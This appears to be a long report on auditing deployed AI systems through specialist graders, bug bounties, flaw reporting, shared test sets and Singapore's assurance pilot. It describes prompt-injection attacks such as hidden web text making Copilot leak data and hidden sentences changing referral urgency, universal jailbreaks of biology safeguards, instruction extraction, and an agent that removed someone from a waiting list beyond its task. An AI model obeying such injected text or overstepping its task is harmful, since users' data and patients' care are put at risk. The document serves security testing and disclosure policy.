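A large developer can hire far more specialists than an independent auditor. When it announced its healthcare products, OpenAI said that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, about 400 times as many outputs as the Stanford reviewers graded. OpenAI used the physicians' feedback to train its models, so their findings could lead directly to improvements, whereas an outside auditor would have to persuade the developer to act.

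Some of this work is adversarial. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the 525 examples in HealthBench Professional came from doctors who were trying to find weaknesses in the models. In total, 190 physicians produced the examples.

On this test, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The physicians' feedback was also used in training, so a high score may partly reflect how well a model has learned what these physicians prefer. A hospital can't treat the result as an independent check, though it could still be correct.

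High averages can also hide the worst answers. Before OpenAI released the product, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated all but about 28 of the responses (99.6 per cent) safe and accurate. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' performance on the original HealthBench fell by a third in the worst case.

OpenAI made both tests public, which partly compensates for the lack of independence. Farrow and colleagues found the gaps in the rubrics only because they could read and rerun the tests. But neither test covers the vendor's product or the hospital's records.

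### Tests written by AI

AI can produce sector tests much faster than specialists can. The inserted errors in the study by Farrow and colleagues are a good example of how this can work:

1. The researchers listed 13 types of medical error from earlier studies, and a panel of clinicians helped to revise the list.
2. Two AI models decided which types could apply to a given answer.
3. Another model inserted one error and left the rest of the answer alone.
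4. A program checked the edit, and an AI judge confirmed that the error was present and could affect the patient's care.

The main tests used 6,344 altered answers. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 answers altered by the same method, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they said the error could change the patient's care. The method is therefore good enough to produce test material in bulk, but in roughly one review in five, the clinician disagreed with the AI judge about whether the error mattered.

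AI can also write the marking criteria. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians checked criteria that an AI system had generated and largely agreed that they were sound. How useful such criteria are depends on the facts that the system has to work with. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested three rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the scores were:

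- 0.67 for broad criteria that an AI model wrote from the question alone
- 0.79 for one general rubric that the researchers wrote by hand and used for every question
- 0.83 for detailed criteria that AI models wrote with access to the medical text behind the correct answer

An AI system that writes tests for the referral assistant would likewise need the hospital's referral rules. Someone would also have to tell it about things that no document records, such as nurses approving 20 summaries with one click on a busy day.

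Automated attackers that work without specialists are also useful. The review by Chang, Hsieh and colleagues lists two, MedFuzz and a set of red-teaming agents, and classes both as implausible because they are designed to mislead the model. Misleading the model is a legitimate part of a security test. A better reason for caution is that without a specialist, nobody may notice if the software tests the model with letters that no hospital would ever receive.

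### The cost and supply of specialists

Grading takes up most of the time a specialist spends on testing. At Stanford, two reviewers read each of the 1,504 responses, making 3,008 readings before any tie-breaks. At a guess of five minutes each, that would be about 250 hours. Stanford's graders were medical students, and the clinicians who helped Farrow and colleagues were volunteers who mostly reviewed 20 answers each. An auditor who needs experienced triage nurses can't count on students or volunteers, and the hospital has to find someone to cover the nurses' shifts. Trabilsy and colleagues also warn that their procedure could be hard to use on a large scale because it needs clinicians' time.

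An AI judge can save many of these hours if the auditor carefully plans how to check its work. At five minutes per reading, two nurses who each read 1,000 summaries would need about 167 hours in total. They could instead have the judge read all the summaries, then check a random 100 of those it passed. But if the judge had missed three harmful summaries, the sample would probably contain none of them, and the nurses would learn little about how often the judge fails.

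Planted errors give a better estimate of the judge's detection rate. The two nurses could approve 60 summaries with known errors, which would take about ten hours, and the auditor could mix these in with the rest. If the judge caught 45, its detection rate would be about 75 per cent, give or take 11 percentage points. The nurses would also read whatever the judge flagged. The estimate is only as good as the planted errors, so they should include subtle ones such as a missing word.

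Some sectors may find it harder to supply specialists for testing. A water company might have only two or three engineers who know a particular plant well, and it needs them to run the plant. The studies described here all come from medicine, so they can't show how well fraud investigators or plant engineers agree with each other, or how well an AI judge would match them.

The specialist should also be independent, which makes the search harder still. The hospital's own triage nurse knows its routines best but may want the assistant to succeed because it saves time, or to fail because it threatens colleagues' jobs. An auditor can bring in a nurse from another hospital to grade the summaries and rate severity, and ask the local nurse to explain the referral rules and correct the test letters. This takes more hours, but the person who judges the assistant has no stake in whether the hospital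 buys it.

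## Bug bounties and the reporting of flaws by outsiders

In an audit, the auditor chooses who tests the system and pays them whether or not they find anything. In a bug bounty, testers decide for themselves whether to take part, and the company pays only for the flaws they find. This lets the company hear from people it would not have thought to hire. But testers go where they can get rewards and access, and the largest AI developers' bounties offer neither for systems that handle a hospital's letters or a bank's case files.

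### From discovery to payment

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page makes Microsoft's Copilot send a user's private details to a stranger. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, the report goes through six steps:

1. Scope: the researcher checks that Microsoft pays for this type of vulnerability in this product. The bounty covers the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test from a personal account.
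2. Rules of engagement: the researcher may not open other people's data without permission, overload the service, trick Microsoft's staff, or go further into a system after breaking in.
3. Submission: the researcher sends the steps that reproduce the attack, the conversation's ID, and an account of what an attacker could do.
4. Reproduction and severity: Microsoft's engineers repeat the attack and rate its severity, which typically takes two weeks.
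5. Payment: Microsoft pays the first person who sends an eligible report. A complete report of a critical information leak earns $12,000, and an incomplete one earns $1,200.
6. Fix and publication: the researcher keeps the vulnerability secret until Microsoft has fixed it, and holds back details that would help attackers for another 30 days.

This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which someone reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. Microsoft controls the timing, and a researcher who sets a deadline for the fix loses the reward. The rule stops attackers from learning about a vulnerability they could still exploit, but it also leaves customers unaware of it until it is fixed. A researcher who disagrees with a severity rating can ask for one review, and Microsoft's second decision is final.

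### Why AI flaws are harder to report

Repeating the same steps usually reproduces an ordinary software bug, but a language model's answers vary, so a company offering a bounty has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. An attack that hijacks a user's AI agent qualifies only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time. A much less reliable attack could still be useful to a criminal, because one that works 20 per cent of the time has about an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

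The number of test runs matters too. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, and so appearing to meet the rule. Longpre and Appel recommend that people who report flaws in a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears, but these mean little unless the reporter also gives the number of attempts.

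It is also harder to agree on what counts as harm. Microsoft's engineers can confirm that a stranger received a user's details, but they may need a clinician to judge a medical summary. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content but doesn't normally pay for them. Google doesn't pay for them either, because it considers a reward programme the wrong format for such issues, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

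Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that different developers' models often have the same flaws, and that a researcher who wants to alert every affected company has to contact each one separately. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form for security reports had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most of the systems asked for the model's name but had no set field for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers need these details to fix the problem.

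### Three proposals and what has come of them

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals. The first is a standard flaw report, together with rules of engagement for researchers. A report on the referral assistant might state that a hidden sentence changed the urgency in 12 of 400 letters sent to version 4.2 on a given date. It would include the sentence, name the policy the failure violates, and have tags such as "prompt injection" and "healthcare" to help the recipient sort it.

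The second proposal was for developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith. Testers need this because many companies' terms of service ban reverse engineering and automated data collection, which are normal parts of security research. Microsoft promises not to sue or report researchers for accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty rules. It also will not give a researcher's name to another affected company without written permission.

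But Microsoft can't make promises on behalf of anyone else. If a researcher tests an AI assistant inside a hospital's network, the hospital can still call the police. A tester of the referral assistant therefore needs permission from everyone involved, just as an auditor does.

The third proposal was a central body that would receive flaw reports and pass them to every affected organisation. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to tags, so that Meta would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models. A hospital could subscribe to the name of its referral assistant. One risk is that a report becomes more likely to leak as more organisations receive it before the flaw is fixed.

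FLARE-AI, a free reporting form, now covers much of the first proposal and the delivery part of the third. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and several security bodies and incident databases. The form has six required fields, and the reporter can send one report to several recipients at once. Setting a publication date that competing companies will respect is harder, because it requires an organisation they all trust.

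Progress on the second proposal is uneven. OpenAI's safety bounty is broader than a normal security bounty, but many smaller companies have no programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent (48 vendors) mentioned AI risks. Among policies that addressed AI, 71 per cent accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17 per cent accepted reports of invented statements.

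Companies that sell applications built on generative AI, like the referral assistant's vendor, typically had a policy for reporting flaws that didn't mention AI. A researcher who found the namesake search could probably report it as an ordinary data leak, but one who found that a hidden sentence changes a referral's urgency would have to guess whether the vendor wanted the report.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

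OpenAI has run several bug bounties in biology, including ones for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, to find out whether people can get dangerous biological information from its models. Applicants for the GPT-5 round had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

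The applicants OpenAI accepted tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer all ten of the company's chemical and biological safety questions without setting off its moderation system. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Everyone had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

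In July 2026, OpenAI turned its latest biology bounty, for GPT-5.5, into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The fixed questions make harm easier to judge, because OpenAI can decide in advance what a dangerous answer would contain, and they give testers a clear target. But a jailbreak that works on only one dangerous topic can earn at most a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, even if that topic is all a terrorist would need.

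A larger problem with the non-disclosure agreement is that it stops a tester who breaks OpenAI's safeguards from warning another developer whose model may have the same flaw. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues wanted to make such warnings easier. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be dangerous, but that reason is weaker once the developers have fixed the flaw.

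A hospital could borrow the design by writing ten invented referral letters and offering a reward for one hidden sentence that makes the assistant mark all ten as urgent. Nurses would agree on the correct urgency beforehand, leaving little to dispute afterwards. The bounty would not uncover the namesake search, because that attack needs no hidden sentence.

### What other developers pay for

Anthropic's bounty is the most similar to OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), testers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, and try to extract answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its latest model with the same safeguards as the public version. Testers may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

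Google and Microsoft pay mainly for attacks that steal data or make a product act against its user. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google's list of eligible attacks includes unauthorised actions, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, and theft of the model itself.

| Programme | Top reward | Pays for | Does not normally pay for |
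|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks on set biological questions | Anything else |
| Anthropic, model safety | $35,000 | Universal jailbreaks on set biological questions | Ordinary security vulnerabilities, which have their own channel |
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Stolen data, unauthorised actions, stolen models | Jailbreaks and other harmful content |
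| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | $30,000, with more possible | Security vulnerabilities that affect customers | Harmful content; injections that affect only the attacker |

Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who jailbreaks Copilot through a weakness in the OpenAI model may therefore earn nothing from either company.

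Microsoft also pays more for traditional hacking. It offers up to $30,000 for an attack that runs the attacker's own code, but only up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that seems closest to changing what an assistant tells its user. For a hospital, the second kind of attack might be more dangerous.

NHS staff are to get the workplace version of Copilot, which the consumer bounty doesn't cover. Microsoft ran a bounty for that version from 17 February to 18 March 2026, with rewards of up to $30,000, but only for people taking part in its live hacking event. Researchers can still report vulnerabilities at other times, and a critical one might qualify for Microsoft's standard award of $5,000.

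### A complaint about low payouts

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these programmes are too narrow and that OpenAI's reproduction rule is too strict. Some of the post's figures are better supported than others.

| Claim in the post | What the companies or news reports show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty began in July 2025 | OpenAI announced it as a new programme on 25 March 2026 |
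| OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payout over three months was $250 | OpenAI's announcement gives no payout figures |
| An attack must work at least 50 per cent of the time | OpenAI applies this to prompt injection and data theft, and gives no figure for its other categories |
| OpenAI's biology bounty pays $25,000 and lasts about three months | OpenAI has since doubled the reward and made the programme ongoing |
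| Anthropic pays up to $35,000 | Anthropic's terms confirm this |
| Google pays at most $20,000 | This is the highest basic reward, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000 |

Depending on the start date, six rewards works out to two a month over three months or about one every two months over 11 months. Either rate is low compared with OpenAI's older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about 12 a month since April 2023. But the older bounty covers a different kind of problem, and researchers have had three years to get used to it.

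An average payout of $250 would be very low for a programme whose maximum, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, is $7,500. It could mean that testers found only minor problems, that few good testers took part, or that OpenAI was stingy. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why. The post sensibly calls for developers to publish examples of both.

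The post also proposes a much lower reproduction threshold, perhaps even a single success, because a terrorist may need only one. That makes sense for the most serious harms. For lesser harms, engineers need to tell a repeatable attack from a chance output so they can check whether a fix has worked. OpenAI's rule may already be more flexible than it looks, since the post quotes programme terms that allow a lower success rate if the harm is serious enough.

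### Reports written by AI

Anyone can now ask an AI model to search software for bugs and write a convincing report, whether or not the bug exists. The developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data that many other programs use, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15 per cent of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5 per cent did in 2025. Each report also took longer to check.

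On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Google's other bounties remain open, and it has promised an update in early 2027. Intel has also suspended a bounty, but it hasn't confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

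AI also helps people find real vulnerabilities. Microsoft recently paid 562 researchers a record $20 million, compared with $17 million for 344 researchers the year before, and partly credits AI for the rise in reports, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. Microsoft allows AI-assisted reports but may suspend people who send many reports that no human has checked. Google's AI bounty also requires people to verify the reports they send.

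These cases mostly concern ordinary software, where an engineer can test a claim by running the code. False reports about a medical assistant could take longer to check. If the referral assistant's vendor received 100 claims of dangerous summaries and only five were real, a nurse who spent half an hour on each would need 50 hours to check them all. The vendor could reduce the number of claims by accepting only vetted testers, as OpenAI does for biology, but it would turn away a nurse who had noticed something important but had no record in security.

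### Why bounties reach hospitals and plants poorly

If money is the only motive, a tester should take part when:

chance of success × reward > cost of the work

A tester with a 1 per cent chance of winning $25,000 earns $250 on average. If the attempt takes 40 hours, that is $6.25 an hour, and OpenAI's increase of the reward to $50,000 raises the hourly figure only to $12.50. A tester who values an hour at $50 would need an 8 per cent chance of winning to make the original reward worthwhile, or 4 per cent at the new one. If a security tester and a nurse each spent 40 hours and split the reward, the required chances would double to 16 and 8 per cent.

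People do take part even when the odds of being paid are worse. In a week-long challenge in February 2025, 339 people tried to break Anthropic's safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 and everyone else got nothing. On average, participants earned $162 and sent the model nearly 900 messages each. Many of them probably came for the puzzle or the reputation they would gain by winning. A fraud investigator or plant engineer has less to gain from a reputation for jailbreaking.

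Professional rules can also prevent testers from being paid. Microsoft requires public-sector employees to get their employer's permission before taking part in its bug bounty programs, and it pays any reward to the employer. A nurse at a public hospital who tested Copilot in the evenings would probably earn nothing herself.

A willing tester still needs access to the system. Anyone can open a chatbot at home, but the referral assistant runs inside the hospital. To test it from outside, someone would have to send a false referral letter, which could take an appointment from a real patient. A water company has even more reason to keep strangers away from the software that monitors its pumps.

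A developer can still dismiss a valid report if its staff lack the specialist knowledge to assess it. If a retired nurse reports that the assistant drops the word "sudden" from opticians' letters, an engineer with no clinician to consult may rate this as a minor wording issue and close the case. Few outsiders will report another flaw to a company that has dismissed an earlier report.

A hospital group or professional body could remove some of these obstacles by running a bounty itself. It could set up a test copy of the system with invented patients, obtain a safe harbour from the vendor and the model developer, and have its own nurses grade the reports. The rewards would still be a problem. Suppose a tester and a nurse each spend 40 hours on the test copy, their time is worth $4,000 in total, and they have a 5 per cent chance of winning $20,000 between them. Their expected reward is $1,000,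 so the organiser would have to pay them another $3,000 to cover their time.

With ten such pairs, the organiser would pay $30,000 in fees even if nobody found anything. Most of the money would then pay for time, as in an audit, and the bounty would lose its main financial advantage. The bounty may still be worthwhile if several hospitals that use the same assistant split the bill.

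## Testing programmes shared by many developers and deployers

Hospitals that use the same referral assistant could share the cost of testing it, as they could share a bounty. Banks with similar fraud software and rival vendors that sell to the same sector could do the same. Sharing helps most when a test is expensive to build and cheap to run again.

### What sharing saves

Suppose a set of test letters, invented patients and marking guides costs $200,000 to build, because nurses have to write and check it, and $10,000 to run on one product. If n firms split the building cost equally, each pays:

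cost per firm = $200,000 ÷ n + $10,000

| Firms sharing the test | Each firm pays | All firms together pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| 100 | $12,000 | $1,200,000 |

The prices are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a test costs much more to build than to run. Twenty firms that each built their own test would spend $4.2 million in total, more than ten times what they would spend sharing one. Most of the saving comes from the first few firms to join. A firm saves $160,000 when a group grows from one to five, but only $8,000 when it grows from 20 to 100, so a scheme can be worthwhile without recruiting a whole sector.

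### What sharing costs

Each firm has a reason to let the others pay. If ten of the 20 hold back, hoping to use the test for free, the other ten would have to pay $30,000 each. Some of those would have paid $20,000 but not $30,000, and every firm that leaves raises the price for the rest. The organisers can collect the money before they build the test and refuse it to firms that didn't pay, but this shuts out the small clinics and vendors that most need it. A government can avoid the problem by paying to build the test.

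Shared tests also leak. A vendor that got hold of the letters could adjust its filter to block all 500 hidden instructions without making it any better at blocking new ones. A neutral body can reduce this risk by running the tests itself and replacing some of the letters every year. Replacing a quarter of them would cost about $50,000, or $2,500 for each of 20 firms. But keeping tests secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. Farrow and colleagues could discover the gaps in HealthBench's rubrics only because OpenAI had published them.

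The best test cases come from real attacks, which firms don't like to describe. If a bank contributes a false invoice that fooled its AI assistant, it reveals the failure to its rivals, and other criminals can copy the invoice if it leaks.

The last drawback is that when a shared test misses a vulnerability, it misses it for every member. If 20 hospitals write their own tests, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing the namesake search, six will miss it on average, but at least one will almost certainly find it and can warn the others. A better-made shared test might have only a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The average number of exposed hospitals would fall to two, but there would be a 10 per cent chance that all 20 were exposed. No member would then know to warn the others, and an attacker who found the vulnerability could use it against all of them.

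Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, similarly warns in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may simply run public test sets or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system, which he considers a useful start but not enough. Leung has an interest in saying this because he sells tailored testing, but the arithmetic supports his claim. A group of hospitals could pay for a common set of letters and have a nurse at each hospital add 50 of her own.

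### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore has tried a looser kind of sharing, in which organisations share methods and lessons but keep their test cases and results private. Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. They covered ten industries, including healthcare and banking.

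The pilot calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five of them had built their applications for client companies to use, which makes them vendors. AI Verify Foundation set these rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live, or intended to go live.
- Testers had to examine the technology itself and not just whether the organisation followed its procedures.
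- They had to test the application as well as any underlying model.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Nine applications were in full use, seven were in a trial version or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and a person checked or acted on the output in 12.

Each deployer listed the risks that worried it most, and the testers examined some of them in the time available.

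| Risk | Applications tested for it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete output | 15 |
| Breach of the sector's regulations or internal rules | 9 |
| Harmful content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

Only three deployers had their applications' security tested, perhaps because most of the applications were for staff and the other deployers felt safe. Of the 17 applications, 15 summarised text and 12 extracted facts from documents. If any of those documents came from outside the organisation, an attacker could have used them to reach the application without a login.

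Testers used red teaming in seven cases, so the table slightly understates how much adversarial work they did. Some of it targeted offensive content. The firm PRISM Eval, for example, made thousands of attempts to get unsafe replies from Changi Airport's public chatbot. Other attacks were more like those of a thief or fraudster. Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets and its own instructions. Another testing firm, Advai, attacked Checkmate's service, which tells people whether a message is a scam. Checkmate feared that fraudsters would get its system to label their messages as genuine. Advai improved its attacks once it knew what each step of the software passed to the next.

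### How the pilot's testers worked

| Method | Cases | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating unusual but innocent situations | 10 | Imitating different kinds of airport passenger to see where the chatbot failed |
| Test data written for one application | 9 | Checking answers against the deployer's own records |
| Red teaming | 7 | Attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation |
| Public benchmarks | 5 | Risks common to many applications, such as toxic language |

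Testers rarely used public benchmarks to test anything specific to a deployer. In 13 of the 17 cases, testers had trouble finding or making suitable test data, the most common problem by far. In five, the connection to the application was slow or limited, and in another five, confidentiality or security rules hindered testing, sometimes by keeping system prompts from the tester. Four testers couldn't see what happened between the input and the final answer. Three struggled because the application gave different answers to the same question.

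Most tests were small. Many pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks and used a few hundred test cases, although two testing firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. The pairs spent much of their time deciding what to test.

AI Verify Foundation's chapter on subject experts describes a role for them at every stage, from narrowing down the risks and choosing the measures to labelling the test data, checking automated graders and deciding what to do about the results. It gives an example of why experts are needed to choose the measures. A standard score for summaries may give equal weight to every fact in a medical report, so a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong could still score well, even though a doctor would consider it useless. Organisations generally knew that they should involve experts early, but underestimated how much of the experts' time the work would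 take. In four cases, testers had difficulty getting access to experts.

The organisers didn't ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. The pilot therefore provides evidence about how to test AI applications, but not about how secure the 17 applications were. Some testers were also reluctant to publish details of their methods, particularly for red teaming, so other testers can learn less from the attacks than from the accuracy tests. We know of some improvements only because participants chose to mention them. For example, Unique, which sells an investment research assistant, reports in *AI Verify Foundation* that the tests helped it adjust the assistant's search and prompts.

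### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had an application that summarised reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue doctors removed. It also recommended when each patient should have the next examination, based on US guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe tested it:

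1. The hospital prepared about 100 old reports with the patients' identities removed, and medical experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each.
2. It changed the application's prompt so that eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, appeared in a fixed format that a program could read.
3. SoftServe turned the US guidelines into a program that worked out the right recommendation from any set of facts.
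4. It compared the application's facts, and then its recommendations, with the experts' answers.
5. It checked that the application's answers were consistent. For example, a report of no adenomas (a type of polyp) shouldn't give a size for the largest adenoma.

The work took about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but SoftServe found that the application sometimes reached the right recommendation from wrong facts, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the output would have missed this. The test was limited because SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases and nobody checked the experts' answers for consistency. Even a perfect score on 100 reports would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3 per cent.

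None of the reports contained an attack, but a security auditor could reuse almost everything SoftServe and the hospital built. The auditor would add a hidden instruction to a copy of each report and see which of the eight facts changed. The experts have already recorded the right answers, so this would take little more of their time.

### A money-laundering assistant

Tookitaki sells software that helps banks detect money laundering. Its AI assistant, FinMate, writes up why the software flagged a customer and answers investigators' questions. The testing firm Resaro examined it in Tookitaki's own test environment, as AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) explains:

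1. Tookitaki chose two risks: false statements, and misuse by the bank's own investigators.
2. With no real bank data available, the testers created artificial alerts for which they knew the facts. Of the 400 samples, 200 were in English, 100 were in Mandarin and 100 contained errors such as missing values, misspelt names or negative ages.
3. FinMate wrote up each alert. Resaro's software extracted the facts from the write-ups and measured precision (the share of stated facts that were correct) and recall (the share of known facts that appeared).
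4. Resaro sent the chatbot 300 questions. Some broke the rules on purpose, for example by asking for another customer's personal details or for tips on getting alerts closed automatically.
5. Software checked whether the chatbot refused the forbidden requests.

Resaro spent about 120 hours on the testing and Tookitaki about 30. Direct costs were 290 Singapore dollars, partly because another company provided the language model for free, so nearly all the expense was people's time. A second vendor could reuse some of the work, such as the artificial alerts and the list of forbidden questions, but couldn't easily reuse the fact-extraction software because Resaro had to write it to handle FinMate's irregular output.

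The misuse test covers a dishonest or careless investigator but not the money launderer, who has the most to gain. The 100 faulty samples imitated careless record-keeping, while a launderer would supply tidy invoices with false prices. Tookitaki assumed that trusted employees would use FinMate when it chose which risks to test.

### The Assurance Sandbox and the Starter Kits

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation made the scheme permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Siew (2025), in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, reports that they added AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection to the subjects it covers. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the Sandbox introduces deployers to testers, who work for up to three months in their own environments, not one provided by the Sandbox, and then publish a case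 study.

The results are still confidential. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), regulators may observe a test unless the participant refuses, and nobody certifies the application at the end. Applicants must add to what the organisers already know, for example by covering an untested industry or type of risk. This stops the scheme from publishing repetitive lessons, but it also means that a hospital that needs a test isn't guaranteed a place. The organisers were working on partial funding for deployers.

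By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned to have a chatbot tested that answers junior doctors' questions about treatments and doses, and the Singapore Academy of Law had a legal research tool tested. Fourtitude, which makes customer-service chatbots, had one tested for data disclosure and resistance to hostile prompts. Fourtitude learned that a company can't copy filters from one system to another, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025).

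The Starter Kit of January 2026 turns what IMDA learned from the pilot into voluntary guidelines. An early draft covered four risks: invented statements, undesirable content, data leakage and hostile prompts. Version 1.0 added a fifth, biased decisions. Testers choose the relevant risks and set pass marks, then run the tests and decide whether the application has passed. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass marks.

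The kit also recommends public test sets, and IMDA is making the tests available through Moonshot, a free toolkit. This saves a small vendor part of the cost of building tests. But the list offers least where tests need to be specific to an application. It has no test set for data leakage, because the data at risk differs between applications, and IMDA says the prompt injection sets may be more useful as examples of attacks to adapt than as ready-made tests. The only specialist field covered is Singapore's law, and that test set was still in development.

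On 14 October 2026, IMDA added a second kit for AI agents, which can act with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive cited, among other incidents, an agent that was asked to book a gym class and removed someone else from the waiting list. An agent could remove a patient from a hospital's waiting list in the same way. Testers using the kit check which tools the agent used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) says the kit draws on work from the Sandbox, so later users benefit from tests that earlier participants paid for. The foundation accredited its first five testing firms the same day the kit was launched.

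### How banks test against real attackers

Banks have shared a method of security testing for longer than language models have been in wide use. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both use threat-led penetration testing, in which the testers copy attackers who are known to target banks. A test goes roughly as follows:

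1. The bank and its supervisor agree on the critical functions to test, such as payments.
2. A specialist firm gathers intelligence on who is likely to attack this bank and how, and turns it into scenarios.
3. Testers follow the scenarios against the bank's live systems for several weeks or months. Only a few people at the bank know, so its defenders react as they would to a real attack.
4. The testers and defenders go through what happened, and the bank agrees a plan of repairs with its supervisor.

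The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that supervisors select to undergo such a test at least every three years. An authority in one country can accept a test that another has overseen, so an international bank needn't repeat it for each supervisor. In some circumstances, DORA also allows pooled tests, in which several banks that depend on the same technology supplier test it together, with one bank leading. A group of hospitals might want a similar test of a vendor's AI assistant.

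Basing each test on intelligence reduces two of the problems of sharing. Each bank gets its own scenarios, so there is no standard set of questions to leak, and the intelligence firm can draw on attacks against many banks without naming them. But building a new test each time is expensive.

DORA's rules for these tests don't mention AI. If an assistant supports a critical function, the testers may attack it, but nothing requires them to try prompt injection. They may reach the payment system with a stolen password and never touch the assistant. A test that measures break-ins could also miss a money launderer trying to get a case closed, because that doesn't require breaking into anything. The bank's fraud team could supply that scenario if asked.

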